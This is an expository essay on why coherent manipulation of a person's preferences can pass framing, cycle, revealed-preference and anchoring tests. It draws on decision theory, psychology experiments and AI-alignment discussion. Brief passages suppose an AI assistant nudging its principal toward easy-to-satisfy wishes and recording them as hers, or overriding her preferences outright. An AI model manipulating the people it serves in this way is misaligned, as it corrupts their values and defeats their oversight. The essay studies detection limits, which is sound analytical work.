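# Why sophisticated manipulation can produce coherent preferences that evade inconsistency tests

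## What are inconsistency tests, and why might they reveal manipulation?

An inconsistency test looks for manipulation by checking a person's choices or stated values for contradictions. The idea is that a value planted by someone else tends to fit badly with the rest of what the person wants, and that this shows when they answer differently worded versions of the same question, or when someone compares what they say with what they do. This matters in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people actually want, because if an AI takes its goals from human preferences, those goals will also reflect any tampering with the preferences.

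Someone prefers one option to another if they would choose it when both were available. A frame is a way of describing or presenting a choice that leaves the options unchanged. For example, a butcher can label the same mince 90 percent lean or 10 percent fat. Preferences are coherent when they do not contradict each other, which means that they contain no cycles (such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) and do not change with the frame. Coherence is a weak requirement that even a miser or a fanatic can meet. The principal is the person or group whose preferences an AI is meant to serve.

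Suppose a retired teacher has an AI assistant that handles her money and letters, which makes her its principal, the person it acts for. If a new acquaintance has talked her into wanting to sign over her house, an assistant that simply learns what she wants will draw up the papers, and it will serve the acquaintance better as it gets better at learning. The assistant could also manipulate her itself, by nudging her toward wishes that are easy to satisfy and then recording them as hers.

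Inverse reinforcement learning is a method in which a system infers people's goals from their behavior. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, listed obstacles to this method in *Alignment Newsletter 38* (2018). People choose with systematic biases that the system must somehow account for, and their preferences seem to change with their surroundings. One response is to run the inference continuously, so that the AI's goals change as people's preferences do. Shah thought this promising, though nobody yet knew how to make it work. But unless the system has some way of telling which changes to follow, it will also follow those caused by the teacher's acquaintance.

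### Four kinds of test

Inconsistency tests are one candidate. They come in four main kinds.

- Put the same choice in different frames. A voter supports a "tax on large estates" and opposes the same levy under the name "death tax".
- Look for cycles among choices. A diner picks the fish over the chicken, the chicken over the pasta, and the pasta over the fish.
- Compare words with deeds. A man says that privacy matters more to him than any convenience, and hands his contact list to every app that asks for it.
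- Ask again at another time. A woman pledges her savings to a cause on the night of a rally and wants nothing to do with it a week later.

If the diner's preferences came from a score *u* for each dish, the scores would have to satisfy *u*(fish) > *u*(chicken) > *u*(pasta) > *u*(fish), which is impossible. The diner can also lose money. If the diner will pay a small fee to swap a dish for a preferred one, then after three swaps the diner has the original dish again and has paid three fees.

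Cycles and reversals between frames are incoherent in the strict sense. Differences between what people say and do, or between their preferences from one week to the next, need more careful interpretation because they can have innocent explanations. The man with the apps may lack willpower, or may not know what the apps collect. The woman may have read the charity's accounts. Shah said in the same newsletter that he expects, and wants, his own stated preferences to change as he learns more. This is legitimate value change, meaning change through a process, such as learning or reflection, that does not wrong or mislead the person.

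People are sometimes aware that their preferences conflict over time. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) cite Ulysses, who asks his crew to bind him to the mast because he foresees that the Sirens' song will change what he wants. He knows about both preferences and sides with his present one. Tversky and Kahneman add that people who face a choice in one frame, however, are normally unaware that another frame exists or that it might change their answer.

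### The disease problem

The same paper contains the standard demonstration of a framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman gave classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. One group of 152 students read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and that two programs could combat it. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A, the sure thing, and 28 percent chose B.

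A second group of 155 people read the same story with different wording. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. In this group, 22 percent chose Program C and 78 percent chose Program D.

Options A and C are the same, since saving 200 out of 600 people means that 400 die, and B and D are also the same. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (one third of 600), so neither option has the better expected result. The majority preference reverses even though only the description differs.

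Each person saw only one version, so no one could give contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least 72 − 22 = 50 percent of such people would take the sure option in the "saved" wording and the gamble in the "die" wording. To test one person, a tester has to ask both versions. Someone who remembers their first answer can repeat it, so the tester has to space the questions out or disguise them.

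Tversky and Kahneman use prospect theory to explain why the majority preference changes with the wording. In this model, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit counts for less than the one before. If *v* is the value a person attaches to an outcome, saving 200 lives is worth more than a third of saving 600, or *v*(200) > ⅓ *v*(600), so saving 200 for certain looks better than a one-third chance of saving 600. Similarly, 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths looks better than the certainty of 400. People also underweight moderate and high probabilities, which strengthens both preferences. Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996) used the same disease problem to explore other possible cognitive causes and proposed a different way of seeing the effect.

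### The case for the tests

Whoever controls the wording can exploit this, and Tversky and Kahneman give a real example. During a debate over letting shops pass card-processing costs on to customers, credit-card industry representatives asked that the price difference be labeled a "cash discount" rather than a "credit-card surcharge". Both labels describe the same pair of prices, but consumers mind paying a surcharge more than missing a discount, so the discount label protects the card companies. It doesn't change what consumers think of card companies or money, so the effect disappears when the label changes.

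The case for inconsistency tests generalizes from influence of this sort. Pressure often works only with particular wording, at a particular time, or in front of a particular person. The retired teacher says in front of her acquaintance that he should have the house, but she tells her sister on the phone that it will of course go to her daughter. Her wish about the house is connected to much else, such as her affection for her daughter and a promise she once made to her late husband. An acquaintance who has worked only on the wish leaves these unchanged. The result is leftover conflict, a clash between the changed preference and the values, beliefs or habits that the influence did not touch. Influence that changes some answers and leaves others as they were is crude manipulation, and we would expect it to produce values that appear under one description and vanish under another.

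Another advantage of the tests is that they don't require a baseline, meaning a record or estimate of what the person valued before the influence or would have valued without it. The tester needs only the person's present answers. Tversky and Kahneman compare frames to viewpoints in a mountain range. If a different peak looks taller when a traveler moves, the traveler can conclude that some of those impressions are wrong without knowing the height of either peak. Similarly, an AI in the assistant's position doesn't know the teacher's true values, and it would be presumptuous to try to define them, but it can still notice that her answers are inconsistent.

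The AI can point out the clash and ask her to think about it without overruling her. This appeals to a standard she already holds. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people generally want their preferences not to depend on how the options are framed, and someone who discovers a reversal will normally reconsider.

It cannot show her which answer to drop. In some of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, the remedy is obvious. When they offered two money gambles side by side, 73 percent of people picked a pair of bets that was strictly worse, once added up, than another pair they could have had. A different group saw the sums already done, and all of them chose the better pair. The disease problem has no such remedy, because seeing both versions together does not settle whether to be cautious or bold with 600 lives. Tversky and Kahneman therefore complain that the modern theory of rational choice,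 whose only criterion is coherence, requires people to resolve their inconsistencies but offers no guidance on how. A failed test could at best show that something is wrong somewhere in the teacher's answers. One would need to know more about her, or about the acquaintance, to say that the house was the planted part.

### The 2018 exchange

In alignment research, the dispute over contradictions as a warning sign goes back to late 2018, to the comments under two short LessWrong posts by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money. *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (GreaterWrong, 2018) discuss what Dai called human safety problems. Designers worry that an AI will behave badly in situations unlike its training, or when an adversary feeds it misleading input, and Dai saw no reason to think that human values are any sturdier.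 A well-meaning AI might corrupt them by accident, and groups with rival values might use their AIs to do it on purpose.

As a partial remedy, Dai suggested that an AI should ultimately answer to idealized humans, such as simulated people in a safe environment beyond any manipulator's reach, and learn from real people only as a practical stand-in. Shah paraphrased this while preparing a summary for his newsletter. If real people faced unfamiliar situations and began "contradicting each other a lot", he wrote, the AI could ignore these "corrupted" values and work out what the idealized humans would say. This is an inconsistency test with a group as the principal, since it looks for contradictions between people.

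Dai objected to using contradictions as the trigger, because the real humans "could all be corrupted in the same direction". Shah replied that this was what he had been trying to say, and he removed the contradictions from his summary. The proposal was therefore only a loose paraphrase, and nobody in the thread defended it. Dai's remark still contains the core of the objection to inconsistency tests, as it applies to groups. If everyone's views shift in the same direction, the shift creates no disagreement for a test to detect.

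The version for a single person came up under the other post. Dai had compared human values to image classifiers, which can fail on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has built specifically to make the system err. Shah thought the analogy weaker than it looked. He fully expected people's quick intuitive judgments to go wrong in unfamiliar surroundings, but people can also reason explicitly and know what they know, and that ought to let them notice when an input is trying to fool them. Dai granted part of this. Intuition and explicit reasoning do check each other, he wrote, and we feel confused when they disagree. (In the other thread a commenter had argued that gut feeling is the real safeguard, since it balks when a grand theory recommends killing a class of people. Dai distrusted gut feeling outside the narrow range of cases that formed it, and came round to seeing each faculty as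 a check on the other.)

This mutual check is an inconsistency test that people run on themselves, and Dai named two ways it can fail. Both faculties can be wrong in the same direction, as happens when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe. Or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He supposed that the check stops human manipulators much of the time but seemed "unlikely to hold up under heavier optimization power", meaning an adversary that searches much harder for whatever will work. He mentioned Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible cases where human manipulators had already beaten it.

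Shah agreed on balance, but argued that explicit reasoning has coped well with environments very different from the one in which humans evolved, so it is less certain to fail under pressure than a classifier is. Dai also asked whether anyone in machine learning had tried making different kinds of systems check each other. Shah, drawing on conversations with colleagues and giving no citations, replied that an adversarial example built for one neural network tends to fool networks of other designs, so combining several mostly does not help. That is suggestive, but a person's gut and reasoning may differ from each other more than two neural networks do. This was a forum discussion in which neither had data on how often the human check fails, and Dai mentioned the cults only in a parenthesis, as a possible example.

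Suppose the teacher's acquaintance is patient, and over two years changes what she thinks of her daughter, how she remembers the promise to her husband and whom she telephones in the evening, as well as what she wants done with the house. This is coherent manipulation, influence that changes a preference together with everything tied to it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's model of overridden preferences is one attempt to treat such a case formally. She now gives the same answer however the question is worded, and whether he or her sister asks. Her assistant runs its tests, finds nothing and draws up the papers. If it takes the result as evidence that nobody has manipulated her, that is false reassurance, because the tests could not have detected this manipulation. People also often fail these tests when nobody has manipulated them. The students who read about the disease reversed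 their choices when the wording changed, and Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in university faculty and physicians.

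## Why can a test of consistency miss a complete change of preferences?

The teacher's assistant finds no inconsistency because coherence depends on how preferences fit together, not on whether they concern houses or daughters. Her new preferences fit together as well as her old ones did.

Decision theorists define consistency with a short list of axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles of preference, and invariance rules out preferences that change with how the options are described. Two more axioms apply to gambles. Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome never outweighs everything else. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved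 in 1947 that anyone who satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a score to each outcome. The axioms do not restrict which utility function it is.

The axioms put little constraint on the content of preferences. If you swap the names of two options, A and D, throughout a coherent set of preferences, the result is still coherent, because none of the axioms refers to A or D. All 24 ways to rank four options without ties are coherent.

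### Eighteen answers without a contradiction

Suppose the teacher could leave her house to her daughter (A), her sister (B), a hospice (C) or the acquaintance (D). At first she ranks them A > B > C > D. Over two years the acquaintance leads her to swap A and D, so her ranking becomes D > B > C > A.

| Pair | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B |
| A or C | A | C |
| A or D | A | D |
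| B or C | B | B |
| B or D | B | D |
| C or D | C | D |

Her assistant asks about all six pairs in three frames: as a gift, as a duty, and as a question of who should go without. All 18 of her answers match the right-hand column, so they contain no cycle and don't change with the wording. Yet her preference has reversed in five of the six pairs. An assistant that had kept the left-hand column would detect this, but that column is a baseline, and inconsistency tests are meant to work without one.

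The test is demanding in other respects. The manipulated teacher passes it every time, but someone who flipped a coin for each answer would pass about once in 11,000 tries, because only 24 of the 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible answer sheets contain no contradiction.

Now suppose that the acquaintance has only talked to her about gifts, and his influence works only in that frame. She ranks D > B > C > A when the assistant asks about gifts and A > B > C > D in the other two frames. Neither ranking contains a cycle, so a search for cycles still finds nothing, but comparing the frames shows that five of the six pairs get a different answer when the question is about gifts. The assistant still can't tell which frame the acquaintance has influenced. Going with the majority of frames would restore the old ranking here, but it would produce the new one if he had influenced two of the three frames.

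Cruder influence might change only one answer, so that she picks D over A when the assistant asks about that pair but otherwise answers as before. She then prefers A to B, B to D and D to A, which is a cycle. To reverse A and D without creating a cycle, the acquaintance has to change other answers too. She cannot keep both A > B and B > D, so at least one of those must change, and so must at least one of A > C and C > D. He therefore has to change at least three of the six answers. With *n* options the minimum is *n* − 1, which he reaches by moving D from the bottom to the top and leaving the rest in order. For ten options, that means nine of the 45 answers. The need for coherence makes manipulation harder, but if the manipulator changes all the necessary answers, the preferences are consistent and the test cannot detect the change.

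### Tests on what people buy

Economists have run consistency tests on real spending for decades. In these tests, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. If *p*ᵢ is the list of prices in week *i* and *x*ᵢ is the bundle she bought, she directly reveals a preference for *x*ᵢ over *x*ⱼ when *p*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ ≤ *p*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ, meaning that *x*ⱼ would have cost no more that week. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids cycles among these comparisons, so if a chain of them leads from one bundle to another, she must never have bought the second when the first would have cost less.

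For example, when tea costs $1 and cake costs $2, she buys one tea and two cakes for $5, although two teas and one cake would cost $4. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys two teas and one cake for $5, although one tea and two cakes would cost $4. Each week she pays $1 more for the combination she rejects in the other week. No fixed preferences can explain both choices if she always prefers more to less.

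Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that is higher when she has more makes every purchase the best she could afford (Crawford and Tian, 2026, *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*). An equivalent condition is that there are numbers *U*ᵢ and λᵢ > 0 for each week such that *U*ᵢ ≤ *U*ⱼ + λⱼ *p*ⱼ·(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) for every pair of weeks. Here *U*ᵢ is how well off she was in week *i*, and λⱼ is what an extra dollar was worth to her in week *j*. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) points out that solving a simple linear program either finds such numbers or shows that none exist.

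Purchases that pass the test therefore maximize some utility function. If the teacher now spends her money on presents for the acquaintance and none on train tickets to her daughter, her purchases still maximize a utility function, though a different one, and so they pass too.

A record that began before the acquaintance arrived might reveal the change, since the early purchases would reflect one set of tastes and the late ones another. But an inconsistency over time has an easy innocent explanation. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, allowed a shopper's taste for a single good to vary from period to period while all her other tastes stayed fixed. They proved that if she buys a different amount of that good in every period, some pattern of changes in that one taste will explain any record. They applied the model to tobacco in Britain, where people had learned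 that smoking was bad for them, and found that tastes shifted away from tobacco most among the more educated. That looks like legitimate value change, but a swindler could produce the same kind of record.

### Power, and against what

The power of a consistency test is how often it would catch someone who was not choosing coherently. Economists usually measure it against an imaginary shopper, introduced by Gary Becker in 1962, who has no preferences and picks at random from whatever the budget allows. Becker showed that a crowd of such shoppers still buys less of a good on average when its price rises. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, simulated 43 of them with an income of 100 each. On average they bought 14.5 units at a price of 4, 22.7 at a price of 2, and 42.6 at a price of 1. But of the 14 shoppers whose individual choices Peck lists,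 four bought less when the price fell from 2 to 1. The averages look sensible because, as *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) explains, a fixed budget buys fewer onions when onions cost more. An AI with a whole town as its principal could therefore find an orderly pattern in the town's average spending even if the people had no preferences.

Tests on individuals are stricter. Stephen Bronars proposed in the 1980s that the power of a GARP test is the chance that Becker's random shopper would fail it. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, calculated this for two experiments. In the first, people divided money between themselves and a partner. Random choosers would have violated GARP 75 percent of the time, and 9 percent of the real participants did. In the second, people traded the size of a prize against the probability of winning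 it. Random choosers would have violated GARP 91 percent of the time, and 44 percent of the real participants did. Both tests could therefore have detected random behavior. A test can't detect anything if no two budgets cross, because one budget then always allows everything the other does and more, so no choices can conflict.

The test's power also falls as the number of goods grows. Crawford and Tian measured the share of all possible choices that satisfy GARP. In an example with two budgets, adding a third good raised this share from 82 to 95 percent. They then ran simulations with prices as widely spread as in the grocery records of 2,100 Denver households. With ten weeks of purchases, more than 90 percent of possible choices passed once there were nine goods, and 99.96 percent passed with 24. With fifty weeks, the rise came later, but the share still reached 95 percent at 20 goods. Choices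 fail only if they form a cycle, which requires her spending in at least one week to lean heavily toward goods that were relatively cheaper in another week. Most ways of dividing money among dozens of goods spread it too thinly for that. Extra assumptions can make the test more powerful. For example, requiring her tastes to divide into six separate groups of four goods lowers the share that passes to 7 percent or less.

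An assistant that only watches the teacher's ordinary spending is therefore running a test that almost anyone would pass. Judging by the coin-flipping figure, it would do better to ask her directly about pairs of options. But a test's power is always measured against a particular alternative, and in all these figures the alternative is random choice. Andreoni and colleagues remark that if everyone in a population chooses consistently with GARP, any experiment has zero power "by definition". They were making a technical point about their null hypothesis, but it also applies to people whose preferences are coherent after manipulation. More questions or better-placed budgets would catch more people who choose at random, but would not detect the manipulated people.

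Some alignment researchers already propose to sort people's answers by consistency. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. They argue that many ratings express no real preference, and that genuine preferences tend to stay stable over time, survive rewording, predict behavior and match related attitudes. When they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. This filter seems a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it would keep manipulated raters, because a thoroughly planted preference would show all four signs. Their opinions would then count for more, since the muddled raters would be gone. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a milder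 version of this problem, in which a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" looks reliable and consistency checks alone can't reveal the misreading. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes a similar point about language models that state preferences on a person's behalf. Their answers need to be self-consistent, but that doesn't guarantee that the values are that person's.

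### One behavior, three explanations

An AI that could see everything a person does, and everything she would do in other circumstances, would still face a version of this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward *R* represents what she wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns that reward into actions, and includes all her biases and lapses. Together they produce her policy, π = *p*(*R*), which lists what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI knows the policy perfectly and has to work out *R*.

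Their Theorem 1 is that for any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. To prove it, they choose the planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is. So even perfect knowledge of behavior can't rule out any reward. That planner is unrealistic, but realistic planners can also leave the reward ambiguous. In another of their examples, opposite rewards explain the same action. Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand.

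Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior doesn't help identify her preferences. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing. If a planner and a reward explain her behavior, you can reverse the reward, pair it with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given, and explain the same behavior with hardly any more code. One of the simplest explanations is that she always wants to do exactly what she does. (This part of the argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has managed to define.) An AI that settled on that explanation would consider the teacher perfectly rational both before and after the acquaintance's manipulation.

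Appendix B applies the model to manipulation. An AI chooses at the start whether to leave a person alone or override her. If it leaves her alone, she follows a policy ideal for her old reward, *R*. If it overrides her, she follows the policy ideal for a new reward, *R*′, which the AI has picked. The AI could override her by anything from propaganda to brain surgery. In the teacher's case, *R* favors her daughter and *R*′ favors the acquaintance.

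Armstrong and Mindermann combine two planners with two rewards, which gives four pairs. One planner is always rational. The other is rational if the AI leaves the person alone, but produces the new behavior whatever she wants if the AI overrides her. One reward is always the old one, *R*. The other, "twisted" reward equals *R* if the AI leaves her alone and *R*′ if it overrides her.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the overridden teacher | Fits her behavior? |
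|---|---|---|---|
| Rational throughout | Twisted | She now wants the acquaintance to have the house and acts on it | Yes |
| Rational only if left alone | Twisted | The AI controls what she does, which happens to be what she now wants | Yes |
| Rational only if left alone | Old | She still wants her daughter to have the house, and the AI makes her act otherwise | Yes |
| Rational throughout | Old | She would do the same whether or not the AI overrode her | No |

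The first three combinations predict the same action in every situation, so observing what she does can't show which is correct. Concluding that the AI has overridden her requires a further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that people are very unlikely to have a reward that switches when an AI intervenes. They call such assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as rational, and no amount of data on behavior can supply them. They point out that people must share many of these assumptions, since people routinely judge one another's preferences and often agree. The assumption about switching rewards is easy to accept when a drug or an operation changes someone overnight, but harder to accept after two years of conversation over tea, because people's wants do change in that time.

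Once they have settled on the old reward, *R*, they can measure the damage as regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available one under a given reward. If *V* is the expected total reward under *R*, the regret of the overridden policy π′ is *V*(best policy) − *V*(π′). If the teacher's old ranking has the scores A = 3, B = 2, C = 1 and D = 0, she gets 0 by leaving the house to the acquaintance when she could have had 3, so the regret is 3. If the scores come from the new ranking, D is worth 3 and the regret is zero.

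The divergence that Armstrong and Mindermann propose to detect is therefore between the new behavior and the old reward, so inspecting the new behavior alone would not reveal it. The overridden person perfectly maximizes *R*′. Her preferences contain no cycles and do not depend on framing, so she would do better on an inconsistency test than Tversky and Kahneman's students, whom nobody had manipulated. The AI in the model also knows how she would have behaved if it had left her alone, whereas the teacher's assistant, if it arrived after the acquaintance, knows only how the teacher behaves now.

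The authors admit that their model has no natural default, so an AI that fails to help a muddled person become perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. They also admit that the model cannot express mental integrity or self-determination. In a footnote, they say there is no theoretical limit to how successfully an AI could manipulate people, but they offer no evidence about what is possible in practice. The appendix shows that a complete override, if anyone could carry one out, would leave no trace in the person's later behavior.

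### What a partial change leaves behind

Defenders of the tests can reply that a swap of two letters makes the manipulator's job look far too easy. According to *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025), people's attitudes are connected through their meanings, logical implication and beliefs about what causes what. The teacher's wish about the house is tied to her daughter and the promise to her husband, but also to her belief that people should keep promises and her view of men who befriend widows with property. If the acquaintance changes only some of these, some conflict remains, and a broad enough set of questions will eventually reveal it.

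Evidence suggests that persuasion normally does not change related attitudes. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) ran survey experiments on members of the public and political elites and found that changing one attitude need not change related ones, even among people whose views usually go together. *Errata on Coppock and Green (2022)* corrects nine misstatements in the article but leaves this result in place, with an average effect on the other attitudes that is small and indistinguishable from zero. In *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, Keskintürk (2025) writes that researchers regularly test whether a change in one belief carries over to others and rarely find that it does.

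This helps the defenders less than it seems to. Someone can hold one of two political opinions that usually go together and reject the other without contradicting themselves, and if people live comfortably with such mismatches, a mismatch is poor evidence of manipulation. The defenders need attitudes to be connected tightly enough that a mismatch counts as a conflict, but loosely enough that changing one attitude doesn't change the others. If the connections are tighter than that, the manipulator may only have to change one attitude to change the rest. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) reports something like this in AI agents, where strengthening one belief also shifted a related belief and left an unimportant one fairly stable. People may be different, but any conflict left in their attitudes may not last either, if they resolve it themselves. In the model in *Using a Cognitive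 Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs* (2021), networks of beliefs tend to move from inconsistent states to consistent ones.

The defenders' argument works when the influence changed some preferences and left others that clash with them, the tester asks about both sides of a clash, and the person says what she actually prefers. Suppose the teacher's new wish is coherent only if 20 other preferences also change, and the acquaintance has changed 17 of them. If her assistant asks about the house and about five of the 20, chosen at random, the chance that it asks about at least one of the three he missed is 60 percent. The chance rises to 89 percent with ten questions and 100 percent with all 20. If he has changed all 20, the chance is zero however many questions the assistant asks. These figures are favorable to the test because they assume that she never answers carelessly and that the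 assistant recognizes every clash it finds.

Changing everything connected to a wish is also a smaller task than changing everything a person thinks. *Opinion polarization in human communities can emerge as a natural consequence* (2022) describes belief systems as modular. Attitudes to free speech, for example, are closely related to attitudes to religious freedom but hardly related to attitudes to homeopathy. The acquaintance has to change what the teacher thinks about the daughter, the promise, the sister and anything else that bears on the house, but he can leave her politics, religion and taste in music alone.

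## How does a planted preference become consistent with later choices?

The teacher's acquaintance has many views to change, but he may not have to change them all himself. People often treat what they have already said or chosen as evidence of what they want, and adjust later answers to match. If he gets her to take one position about the house, she may adjust some of her other views without realizing it. Psychologists have studied this mostly with prices, survey answers and imaginary job offers, where an experimenter can plant the first answer and see how it affects later ones.

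### Sensible prices on a random base

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 MIT business students six products with an average retail price of about $70: a cordless keyboard, a cordless trackball, two wines, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, and then named the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. The digits were unrelated to the products' value, yet students with numbers above the median offered 57 to 107 percent more than the others, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the 20 percent of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the 20 percent with the lowest offered $16.

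Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. They knew how similar products compared, even though they had little idea what the products were worth to them. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. The starting number is an anchor that shifts all their prices up or down without changing the order.

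They explain it with an example. Someone would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one, and has no firmer view than that. Her social security number ends in 25, so she has to say whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle. Her range doesn't settle the question, but she has to answer, and she says yes. This limits what she can sensibly say next. The ordinary wine must now be worth $25 to $30 to her, and the rare wine at least $25. If she had said no, the ordinary wine would be worth less than $25, and the rare one might be worth as little as $10. Either way her later prices will be orderly, although they rest on an answer that could have gone the other way. (Ariely and colleagues leave open how she makes that first choice and why a higher number pulls it up.)

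They think this is how shoppers can obey the axioms of revealed preference without revealing true preferences. A person who remembered all her earlier choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, but only because she was matching her new choices to her old ones. Her purchases could then satisfy GARP, and by Afriat's theorem some utility function would fit them, even if two digits on a card had determined its shape.

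The students might have taken the first question as a hint about the market price, so in their second experiment Ariely and colleagues used something with no market price that people could sample beforehand. In this experiment, 132 people, mostly MIT students, listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream over headphones. The researchers asked some whether, hypothetically, they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and gave the rest no figure. In each of nine rounds, everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the noise, and a computer drew a random price. Anyone who had asked for less than that price heard the noise and received the price, so it was best to answer honestly.

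People asked for about 60 cents on average after the 50-cent question, 40 cents after the 10-cent question, and 44 cents when they had seen no figure first. Every group asked for more money to hear longer noises, and the ratios between prices for different lengths were about the same across groups.

The procedure included a small inconsistency test. After each price, the computer asked whether the person would listen for 5 cents less and for 5 cents more, and it asked anyone whose answers conflicted with their price to reconsider. This could catch a careless price but not the anchor's influence on it. The gap between the groups did not shrink significantly over the nine rounds.

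In the third experiment, people based their later prices on their first one. Ariely and colleagues made the noises ten times longer and the payments ten times larger, and took the anchor from the first three digits of each person's social security number. Some of the 90 participants priced the shortest noise first and others the longest. Both groups started fairly close to the average anchor of about $5, then raised their prices for longer noises or lowered them for shorter ones.

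| Length of noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Each column makes sense by itself, but people who started with the short noise wanted more money for 300 seconds than the others wanted for 600. As in the disease problem, the contradiction appears only when someone compares the groups, so questioning one participant would not reveal it.

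First answers also outlasted later influences. When 44 people heard three different noises with three different anchors, those whose anchors started at 10 cents and ended at 90 asked for 45 cents for the last noise, while those whose anchors started at 90 and ended at 10 asked for 63. If people had followed only the latest anchor, the first group would have asked for more.

A market did not correct the effect either. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight people bid against one another for the chance to be paid to hear the noise. The average bid for 60 seconds was 67 cents in groups that had seen a 10-cent anchor and $2.11 in groups that had seen a $1 anchor. Over the rounds, bids converged within each group but not between the two kinds of group. An AI whose principal was one of these groups would have seen growing agreement, a small version of Dai's worry that everyone might be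 corrupted in the same direction.

### Does the effect survive replication?

Other researchers have had trouble finding anchoring effects this large. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the second experiment with 116 students in Bologna, using the same noise. Participants asked for 25.2 cents on average after the high anchor and 19.6 after the low one. The difference was 29 percent, compared with 50 percent in the original, and could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.25). Measured against the spread of people's answers, the effect was less than a third of the original. Like Ariely and colleagues, Maniadis, Tufano and List counted any answer above 100 cents as 101. Without that step, the two averages were almost identical.

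Maniadis and colleagues also questioned a test statistic in the original paper. It has 126 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on how many people are included in the calculation, but the two groups it compares should have contained only about 88 people. A likely innocent explanation is that the test estimated normal variation from all six groups in the experiment. These had 132 people in total, which gives 132 − 6 = 126 degrees of freedom. Nobody can check this, because the original data from this experiment are lost.

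Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson replied on Data Colada, the blog where they scrutinize published research. Their 2013 post, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that the new experiment was too imprecise to count as a failure to replicate, because its results were consistent with both no effect and a sizable one. Nearly half of the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less, so they had little room to fall, and rounding to the nearest 5 cents would hide small differences. The length of the noise also had a smaller effect in Bologna, and relative to that effect, the anchor mattered about as much as it had in the original experiment. Simonsohn also repeats the social security experiment with his students every year, and the post reports a successful run that used a ticket to see Jerry Seinfeld.

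The Bologna result is therefore stronger evidence against the originally reported size of the effect than against its existence. Maniadis and colleagues themselves did not regard one small experiment as conclusive.

Later results are similar. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only very weak anchoring when they re-examined how people value ordinary goods, as Collins notes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) describe the evidence on preferences as inconsistent, although anchoring in classic estimation tasks is robust. Maniadis also worked on a meta-analysis, which pooled 53 studies of what people would pay or accept and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools research on anchoring more broadly. It found that the effect stays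 large after correction for publication bias but shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number. It also links financial incentives to weaker effects, while the meta-analysis of prices found that they made no clear difference.

The weak effects of random anchors offer limited reassurance, because a manipulator has no reason to use a random number. In the analysis of 53 studies, effects were larger when anchors were not random and when experiments took place outside the laboratory. It may be partly reasonable for people to respond more to a number someone has chosen, since it can carry information. The acquaintance could exploit this by mentioning what "people usually leave" to a friend who has looked after them.

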